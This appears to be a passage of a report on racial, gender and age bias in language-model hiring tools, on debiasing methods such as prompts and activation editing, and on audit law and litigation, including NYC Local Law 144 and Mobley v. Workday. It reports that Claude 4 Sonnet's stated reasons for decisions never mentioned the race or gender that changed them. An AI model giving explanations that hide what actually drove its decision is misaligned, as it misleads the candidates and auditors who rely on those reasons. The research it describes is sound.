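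Other studies also found that instructions were unreliable. In the Japanese test by Hoffstedde and colleagues, telling the models to disregard name and gender reduced women's advantage only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change within the margin of error. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tried several instructions on four models that assessed mortgage applications, and no instruction narrowed the gaps in all four.

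An instruction can remove a gap by making the model useless. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested Gemma 2B, a small model that accepted about 64% of invented applicants. The instruction "Do not discriminate" more than doubled its racial bias. Telling it that ignoring race was very important cut the bias to zero, because the model then rejected everyone. An auditor therefore has to check the overall pass rate and whether the model still selects better-qualified candidates more often.

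Christian and Mazor found that telling models to ignore race and gender reduced some of the gaps between groups but moved individual answers further from the answers given to redacted applications. For GPT-4.1, the typical distance rose from 3.85 to 4.64. The instruction had partly balanced the errors between groups while making the typical error larger. Averages hide this problem, but an auditor can detect it by comparing each answer with the answer to a redacted version of the same application.

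### Changing the output format

An employer can try to reduce bias by asking the model for a score instead of a yes or no, or for reasons before the decision. The table above shows that the benefit of reasoning can be fragile. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking for reasons did not reliably reduce gender bias in older models, but made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. In *Monocultural Biases*, switching from comparing candidates to rating them one at a time did not remove the shift against older candidates.

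A model's written reasons may not show that a candidate's race or gender affected its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. In one example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her technical skills from government work were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

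Arcuschin and colleagues found that the reasoning cited the trait in many combinations of model and trait, but not in all. So reading explanations can catch some bias, but an explanation that never mentions race is no evidence that race had no effect. The way to check for an effect is a matched test that uses the new format.

### Editing the model's internal representations

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each of its layers. Karvonen and Marks edited these lists to neutralise information about race and gender. Their method has four steps, which they applied separately to each layer and attribute:

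1. Run the model on short invented texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number by its usual variation and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, **u**, along which the groups differ.
3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along **u**, and take the midpoint, *b*.
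4. When the model scores a candidate, move every activation **v** to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest of it unchanged:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

In a simplified case where each activation has two numbers and there is no adjustment for variation, the group averages might be (5, 5) and (2, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so **u** is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 7 and 2 along this direction, and their midpoint is 4.5. A new activation of (6, 3) lies at 6, which is 1.5 past the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (5.1, 1.8). The edit moves every candidate's activation to 4.5 along this direction, whatever their group.

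With the edit, gaps in the four open models were typically under 1 point and never above 2.5. The edit also reduced the gap from college affiliation, although Karvonen and Marks had built the edit from texts unrelated to colleges. This suggests the models had been responding at least partly to race and not only to the colleges' prestige.

The table shows two possible drawbacks. The middle column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last column gives the share of candidates accepted with realistic prompts.

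| Model | MMLU, before and after | Accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the largest change. Raising white candidates to the Black candidates' rate would lift the average by half the race gap, or at most 6 points. Raising men to the women's rate would add at most another 6. Gemma-3 12B's average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit also made the model less strict. An employer would have to reset its cut-off and check that the edited model still ranks qualified candidates above unqualified ones, which MMLU does not measure.

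The edit may also miss information that lies outside the chosen direction, or remove information that matters for the job. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns of both problems and adds that removing too little can give a false sense of protection. An earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan cut Gemma 2B's racial bias by 37% to 57%, but could fail when the prompt's format changed. Karvonen and Marks's version worked across several prompts, although no published study appears to have repeated it on newer models. Their edit covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women, so age and nationality would need their own directions and tests. The edit also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which most employers that use a commercial model don't have.

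The same kind of access makes it possible to check for bias that a model's outputs don't show. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found that open models treated mortgage applicants with Black and white names the same, yet the models' activations differed by race. Amplifying this difference inside a model could reverse its decisions. The amplification was far larger than any natural difference, so it doesn't show that ordinary prompts would do the same. More worryingly for employers, a second model could write prompts that brought out a bias without explicitly asking for one.

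### Different cut-offs for different groups

If a score underrates one group, the employer could lower the cut-off for that group. In the earlier regression example, women who scored 6 performed as well as men who scored 7, so cut-offs of 6 for women and 7 for men would correct the error. There is also some case for a lower cut-off when the same score predicts the same performance in both groups, because an imperfect score can still reject a larger share of the capable people in the lower-scoring group.

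Adjusting scores or cut-offs by group is usually unlawful in the US. During the 1980s, public employment offices ranked people's aptitude test results within their own ethnic group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this practice and barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is less clear whether an LLM's rating of a résumé counts as such a test, but rejecting a man with a score that would have passed a woman is direct discrimination either way. EU and UK law allow employers to give some preference to under-represented groups when candidates are equally qualified, but generally not to hold those groups to a lower standard.

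The objection is serious. The man who scores 6.5 is rejected because of the average performance of other men, and discrimination law forbids the same kind of reasoning when it harms women. A matched test would expose the rule, since two applications that score 6.5 and differ only in gender would get different decisions. Supporters of the rule can reply that the single cut-off already treats equally capable people unequally. That is a good reason to distrust the score, but it is legally safer to replace the score with a measure that predicts equally well for both groups.

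An employer can also lower the cut-off for everyone and assess more people at the next stage. In an earlier example, women's impact ratio was 0.67 when the top 5% passed and 0.85 when half did. Passing half requires ten times as many second assessments, and the gap may reappear in the second stage, so the employer has to measure selection rates at both stages.

### Human review

A reviewer can overrule a biased score, but may follow it instead. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates to interview in 1,526 scenarios. Each scenario had five résumés and a four-minute limit, and most included recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious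 associations beforehand increased their selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by 13%.

The main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject the AI's advice. Real recruiters with more time and clearer differences between candidates might follow it less. Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters at Jobindex, who could view a list of recommended candidates and then search for more themselves. The table gives women's impact ratios.

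| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, without review | 0.71 |
| Contacted from the AI's list after review | 0.79 |
| Found by recruiters' own search after they had looked at the list | 0.88 |
| All those contacted when recruiters looked at the list | 0.85 |
| All those contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

Recruiters narrowed the gap, most of all when they did their own searches. But they chose which jobs to use the list for, so the last two rows may differ because the jobs were different. The ratios also compare selected candidates with everyone in the database, not with those qualified for each job, so they don't measure how much of the gap was bias.

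An employer can measure how much its reviewers rely on the AI by giving them past applications with the label "recommended" assigned at random. Suppose reviewers pick 70% of candidates with the label and 30% of those without it. If the real system recommends 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and the groups are otherwise alike, reviewers will pick 54% of group A and 50% of group B. Review would then shrink the gap from 10 points to 4. Reviewers also can't pick candidates whose applications they never receive, so the employer has to send them some of the applications the system rejected.

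### Retesting the corrected system

The employer has to retest a corrected system with the prompt, company description, cut-off and reviewers it will use in practice, and repeat the test after every change of model. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the 2023 model had a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names. A fixed adjustment that cancelled this gap would have widened the 2024 model's gap in favour of Black names from 0.61 to 2.73 points, and created a gap of about 2.12 points in the 2026 model, which had no significant gap.

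The directions used in an internal edit have to be found again for each model, because the numbers inside one model don't correspond to those inside another. An employer should insist on a fixed version where it can, to avoid unannounced updates, and otherwise rerun the same set of matched applications on a regular schedule.

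## What the law requires of audits and how required audits have worked

Discrimination law covers most scoring systems, but it rarely requires employers to test them for bias. New York City is the main exception, and its record since 2023 is the best evidence of what required audits achieve. Elsewhere, employers usually test because a court or regulator might later ask whether they did.

### New York City's Local Law 144

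An employer in New York City may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's rules don't oblige the employer to offer another selection process, although DLA Piper describes a right for candidates to "opt out" by asking for one.

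The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or nationality. The audit has no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool that passes women at half the rate it passes men, as long as the employer publishes the figure. Other laws may still make the tool unlawful.

Many scoring systems fall outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's summary, a tool qualifies only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. If a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the ranking has in practice rejected 950 people. The employer can still argue that no audit is required because the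 recruiter gives experience more weight than rank. The law also covers only tools in which a computer works out at least some of the inputs or weights, so it doesn't require an audit of a points table written by hand or a rule like iTutorGroup's age limit.

### Who counts as independent

New York's rules disqualify an auditor who helped to build, use or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

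The auditor also has a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may exclude data from particular periods if the published summary discloses this.

Working closely with a company can give an auditor better access but also compromise the audit. For *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Christo Wilson and colleagues examined the source code of pymetrics, a company that scored candidates with online games. Few outsiders get to see such code. But pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. Readers can therefore trust the paper's description of the code more than its choice of what to test.

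### How few employers post an audit

Two months after enforcement began in July 2023, Fleischer-Black had found only five companies with public audit results (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In the largest search, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

That is under 5% of the employers, but the compliance rate is unknown because outsiders can't tell how many of the 391 had a tool that the law covers. If 10% did, 39 employers should have posted an audit and 46% of them complied. If 60% did, the compliance rate is 8%. An employer with no audit on its site may use no tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a missing report supports no conclusion about any single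 employer. A published report may also be wrong. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* notes that the law has no provision for checking what employers publish.

### The State Comptroller's review

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called it "ineffective".

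The department had relied on complaints, and it received only two in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). That count is a poor measure of how employers behaved, because candidates seldom learn that a tool scored them, and those who tried to complain could easily fail to get through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

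The department had also looked at 32 companies that had at least tried to comply by publishing audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Queens Ledger's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* reports this as problems in more than half of the audits, but 17 problems would affect more than half only if each were in a different audit.

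DCWP replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and too few resources to do more than respond to complaints. The lack of evidence carries little weight, because DCWP had hardly looked for any. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including those to handle complaints better, get technical help from the city's technology office and monitor whether audits are renewed each year. The three it did not fully accept were arguably the most important: to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, and to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found.

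Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City Council has ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees (New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026)), and a bill introduced in May would create an office with its own complaint portal. These changes add capacity, but finding out whether more employers now publish sound audits would require repeating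 the Comptroller's exercise.

The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). An employer that used a tool for a year without an audit could therefore be fined up to $500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500. But there were only two complaints in two years, so few employers had much reason to expect such a fine.

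### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases. The EEOC had already backed the applicant who sued the software company Workday. It cited its own guidance on measuring adverse impact from algorithms, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC's earlier position was that disparate impact applies fully to algorithms. Mills still describes this as the agency's view, but the Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the Uniform Guidelines weighs against that position.

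An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, so candidates can still sue under it, though now with little help from the government. Direct discrimination, or disparate treatment, remains a federal priority. Most recent language models that show a gap in matched tests favour women or Black candidates, and a white or male applicant could use such a result as evidence of disparate treatment. An employer that stops testing because the federal government no longer prioritises disparate impact is therefore taking a risk.

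### Four states

Illinois, California, Colorado and Connecticut have all passed rules on automated hiring decisions, and none of them requires an independent bias audit.

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), they prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions. An employer can break the law through a discriminatory effect it did not intend. The amendments also forbid using postcodes as a proxy for a protected attribute. The act covers age, national origin and citizenship status, so Illinois protects the two attributes missing from New York's audit, age and nationality, but does not require employers to test for bias by either.

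California's Civil Rights Council applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems from 1 October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. They don't have to run a bias test, but a court can consider whether they ran one, how good it was and what they did about the result.

Colorado has dropped a planned requirement that employers assess their systems every year. The requirement was part of the state's 2024 AI Act, which would also have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature first postponed the act and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and requires notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and a chance to have a person review them. Mills attributes the reasonable-care standard to the new law, but it was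 in the 2024 act.

Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to defend a discrimination claim by arguing that an automated tool made the decision. Mills calls this the strictest liability rule in any state. It probably mostly confirms existing law, since employers were already responsible for selection procedures that others had built. Connecticut's definition of a covered tool may matter more. It includes any score, rank or recommendation that "meaningfully alters" the outcome, which would cover a ranking from which a recruiter reads only the top 50 candidates. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account but doesn't have to. Fuller duties to inform candidates begin in October 2027.

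These rules may not last. In December 2025, another executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and none of them hired him. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. His case is now the main test of whether a company that supplies a scoring system can be liable for discrimination.

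US employment law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. It accepted that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others (Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). This argument is stronger the more a tool decides without a person, so a vendor whose software only sorts applications by date would face little risk of being treated as an agent.

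The age claim has gone furthest. On 16 May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a collective action, which lets Mobley notify people in a similar position so that they can join. The order allows Workday to ask later for the group to be broken up. More than 15,000 people have joined. However, two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Neither decision binds the California court, which has allowed the claim to proceed.

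On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin mostly denied Workday's motion to dismiss the latest version of the complaint. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that under California law a vendor acting for an employer is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable too. She also held that the state's law can apply to screening that Workday does from its California headquarters, even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere. If that second holding stands, one state's law could apply to a vendor's scoring of candidates across the country.

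The judge also allowed a claim to proceed that alleges the software can screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, and she did not weigh the evidence for it. Workday answered that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That would rule out direct use of age or race, but not the use of proxies.

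The ruling came at a stage when a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break the law. It did not approve a class action, although Gao and colleagues' description could suggest that it did.

On 10 November 2026 Workday moved to break up the age collective, which would leave each member to sue alone. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which links to both court filings, sets out the main arguments:

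- Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the great majority of the 15,000.
- Recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court would have to examine every job separately.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

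The last argument is weak as evidence about bias, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections from every kind of employer. A useful comparison would check whether, among all applicants, older ones did worse relative to younger ones where the feature was on than where it was off. The point about missing ages is much stronger. The claim that has advanced furthest in court depends on age, which employers and required audits seldom record. The hearing on both filings is set for 9 March 2027.

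On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge also ruled that Workday need not give the plaintiffs its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, over which it had no legal control. She held that Workday had not waived confidentiality by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet. Part of her reasoning was that Workday had not submitted the test data to a regulator. A law requiring companies to submit such data would therefore weaken their claim to secrecy.

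A second case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, alleges that Eightfold builds profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure. It relies on consumer-reporting law, according to Mills, so the applicants may not need to prove any gap between groups.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it filters applications, evaluates candidates, decides on university admissions or helps to examine visa applications. Like New York's law, the Act does not cover a points table that people wrote entirely by hand.

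The developer has most of the duties. It must manage risks, examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The employer must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system and tell candidates that it is in use. An amendment passed in 2026 postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

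The EU AI Act sets no metric or threshold for bias. For recruitment tools, the developer normally checks its own compliance, without an outside auditor, and then registers the system in an EU database. The public can learn from the registration that a system exists, but not how its selection rates differ between groups.

The act's exception lets a developer use ethnicity data to detect and correct bias only where this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. The developer must limit and record access to the data, not pass it on to others, delete it once the bias is corrected, and document why it was needed. Using the exception is optional, so a developer that prefers not to know whether its system is biased can decline, though it would then find it harder to show that it had examined its data properly.

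### The UK regulator's own audits

In the UK, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, itself audited developers and suppliers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent, and reported the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all of them in full or in part.

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected attributes. Others inferred gender or ethnicity from a candidate's name or application, often without the candidate's knowledge, and some companies then used these inferences to test for bias. The regulator considered these inferences too inaccurate for that purpose. An impact ratio would probably have missed the filters, since it measures who passed, not which filters recruiters could use.

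The auditors had no commercial tie to the companies and could question staff and inspect records. But companies that agree to a visit may be better than average. The report also doesn't name the companies it covers, so an employer choosing a supplier learns what goes wrong in the industry but not which products have the problems.

### The regimes side by side

| | Attributes covered | Test required | Auditor's independence | Publication | Penalty |
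|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Sex, race and ethnicity | Impact ratios, every year | No role or financial interest in the tool; the audited side chooses and pays | Summary on the employer's website | Up to $1,500 per violation per day |
| EU, from December 2027 | All those in EU discrimination law | Developer examines its data for bias; no set metric | None; developer assesses itself | Entry in a database, without test results | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
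| UK | All those in equality law | No fixed bias test; regulator can audit | Regulator does the audit | Summary without company names | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, for data protection breaches |
| Illinois | Includes age, national origin and citizenship status | None | None | Notice of AI use | Damages and civil penalties |
| California | Includes age and national origin | None, but tests count as evidence | None | No test results | Damages |
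| Colorado, from January 2027 | Not tied to particular attributes | None | None | Notices and explanations to candidates | Civil penalties |
| Connecticut | All those in state discrimination law | None, but the commission may consider tests | None | Notices to candidates from October 2027 | Those of existing discrimination law |

New York has the most specific test and covers the fewest attributes. The broadest laws leave the test to the employer or developer.

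### Should audits be compulsory?

The case for requiring audits by law is that bias may otherwise go undetected. A rejected candidate does not learn how others scored, and the clearest evidence of a modest bias is usually in the vendor's records. The dispute over evidence involving Workday, which has more than 11,500 customers, shows how hard it is for outsiders to obtain such records after the fact. Companies that could find a gap between groups also have a reason not to look, because a documented gap can help someone sue them.

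The most common objection to required audits is their cost, and it is a fair one for small employers. A firm with 60 applicants a year would pay for an audit whose impact ratios mean almost nothing. But the law can place the duty on the vendor, and New York already lets employers share an audit based on pooled data. A matched test with 5,000 pairs takes 10,000 requests, and at 1,500 tokens each and $3 per million tokens, the input costs $45. Most of the expense is expert time, which the vendor can spread over its customers. The vendor's audit can't cover a prompt or cut-off that the employer has changed, so large employers would need their own check.

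Others object that the required measurements are too narrow to be worth making. Before the law took effect, Fortune (2021) reported a critic's complaint that the council had watered the bill down to cover only race, ethnicity and gender. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the groups covered, the metrics and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They run a firm that sells audits and would gain from broader ones, but the criticism is sound. A vendor that has to publish only sex and ethnicity ratios can improve those and leave an age penalty in place. This is a reason to add matched tests and more attributes. Age is the easiest to add where the employer has dates of birth, while nationality would first need an agreed method.

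The most serious objection to audits is that they can shield biased scoring from scrutiny. An employer can post a favourable summary from an auditor it chose, and a vendor can advertise its bias testing while its lawyers keep the results confidential. If the law also granted immunity to anyone with an audit, even a weak audit would be worth having. But careful employers would have less reason to look for problems if the law gave them no credit for doing so. California's approach seems the most sensible, because a court there can weigh the quality of the test and how the employer responded to the results.

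The regulator could also choose the auditor, or rerun a random sample of audits from the underlying data. In New York, without any new law, people with no stake in 32 published audits reread them and found at least 17 problems, where the first reading had found one.
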